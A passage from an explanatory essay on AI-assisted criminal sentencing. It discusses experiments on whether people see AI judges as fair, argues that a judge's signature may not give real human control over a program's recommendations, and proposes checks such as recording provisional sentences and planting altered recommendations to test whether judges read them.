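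### Do people think an AI court is fair?

Some people worry that defendants would reject a sentence from a machine. Research that predates AI judges found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that seemed unfair could weaken respect for the law even if its sentences were good.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in two experiments, published in 2022 as *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants read about a legal proceeding, in some versions about bail or a criminal sentence, and rated how fair it was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the person concerned had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision.

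Participants thought human judges were fairer on the whole. Giving people a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to understand each narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons participants rated the AI court no less fair than a human one. Human courts can also offer hearings and clear reasons, so this matters most where judges are too busy to provide them.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that the gap had more to do with whether people believed the judge would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than with whether they believed it would understand them or let them speak. If so, people might come to accept the imagined system once they had good evidence that its sentences were better.

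But the participants were reading about other people's cases, and a man about to lose his liberty may care more about being understood. The man who told Bell and colleagues that he couldn't explain his situation to a computer was talking about his own probation. The experiments measured whether people would see an AI court as fair, not whether anyone in it has the standing to condemn. The public could be satisfied with an AI court and still have lost something Taylor thinks valuable, just as people can be content with a judge who takes bribes as long as they don't know about it.

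### Why a signature may not be enough

Judge Joe would comply with several of these rules. If ProTRACTOR recommends fourteen months and he signs the order, a human has formally made the final decision. He also meets the EU's requirement that he be able to override the program, even though he never does.

Taylor compares this with debates about autonomous weapons. A commander who can veto a weapon's choice of target has little real control if he lacks the time to check it, the knowledge to question it or the confidence to overrule it. A judge with a long list of cases and a program she can't inspect may be in the same position. The arrangement can also be unfair to her, since the public will blame her for a bad sentence she had no real chance to catch.

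Judges have often overridden simple risk scores, so they will not necessarily approve whatever a program proposes. But they may find a fully drafted judgment, like those in Shenzhen, harder to reject.

Gujarat's policy avoids this problem by keeping AI out of sentencing altogether. But it would also rule out useful help, perhaps including the program that points out an unmentioned mother. The ban would also be hard to enforce against a judge who consults a chatbot at home and writes up the answer in her own words.

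A court that does allow recommendations could ask the judge to record her own provisional sentence before she sees the program's. Suppose she writes down nine months for the burglar, then sees a recommendation of fourteen and settles on thirteen. The record would show that the program had moved her four-fifths of the way to its recommendation. If that happened in most of her cases, the court would know that the program was largely setting her sentences. If she changed her sentence in some cases but not others, and could explain why, she would have a better claim to have judged the burglar herself.

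The court could also check whether the judge reads the recommendations she signs. Staff might alter 20 of the 1,000 she receives in a year, for example by changing 14 months to 41, and correct any she missed before the sentence took effect. Catching 19 would show that she was paying attention, but if she caught only two, she would be signing sentences she had not considered, and the AI would in effect have decided the burglar's.
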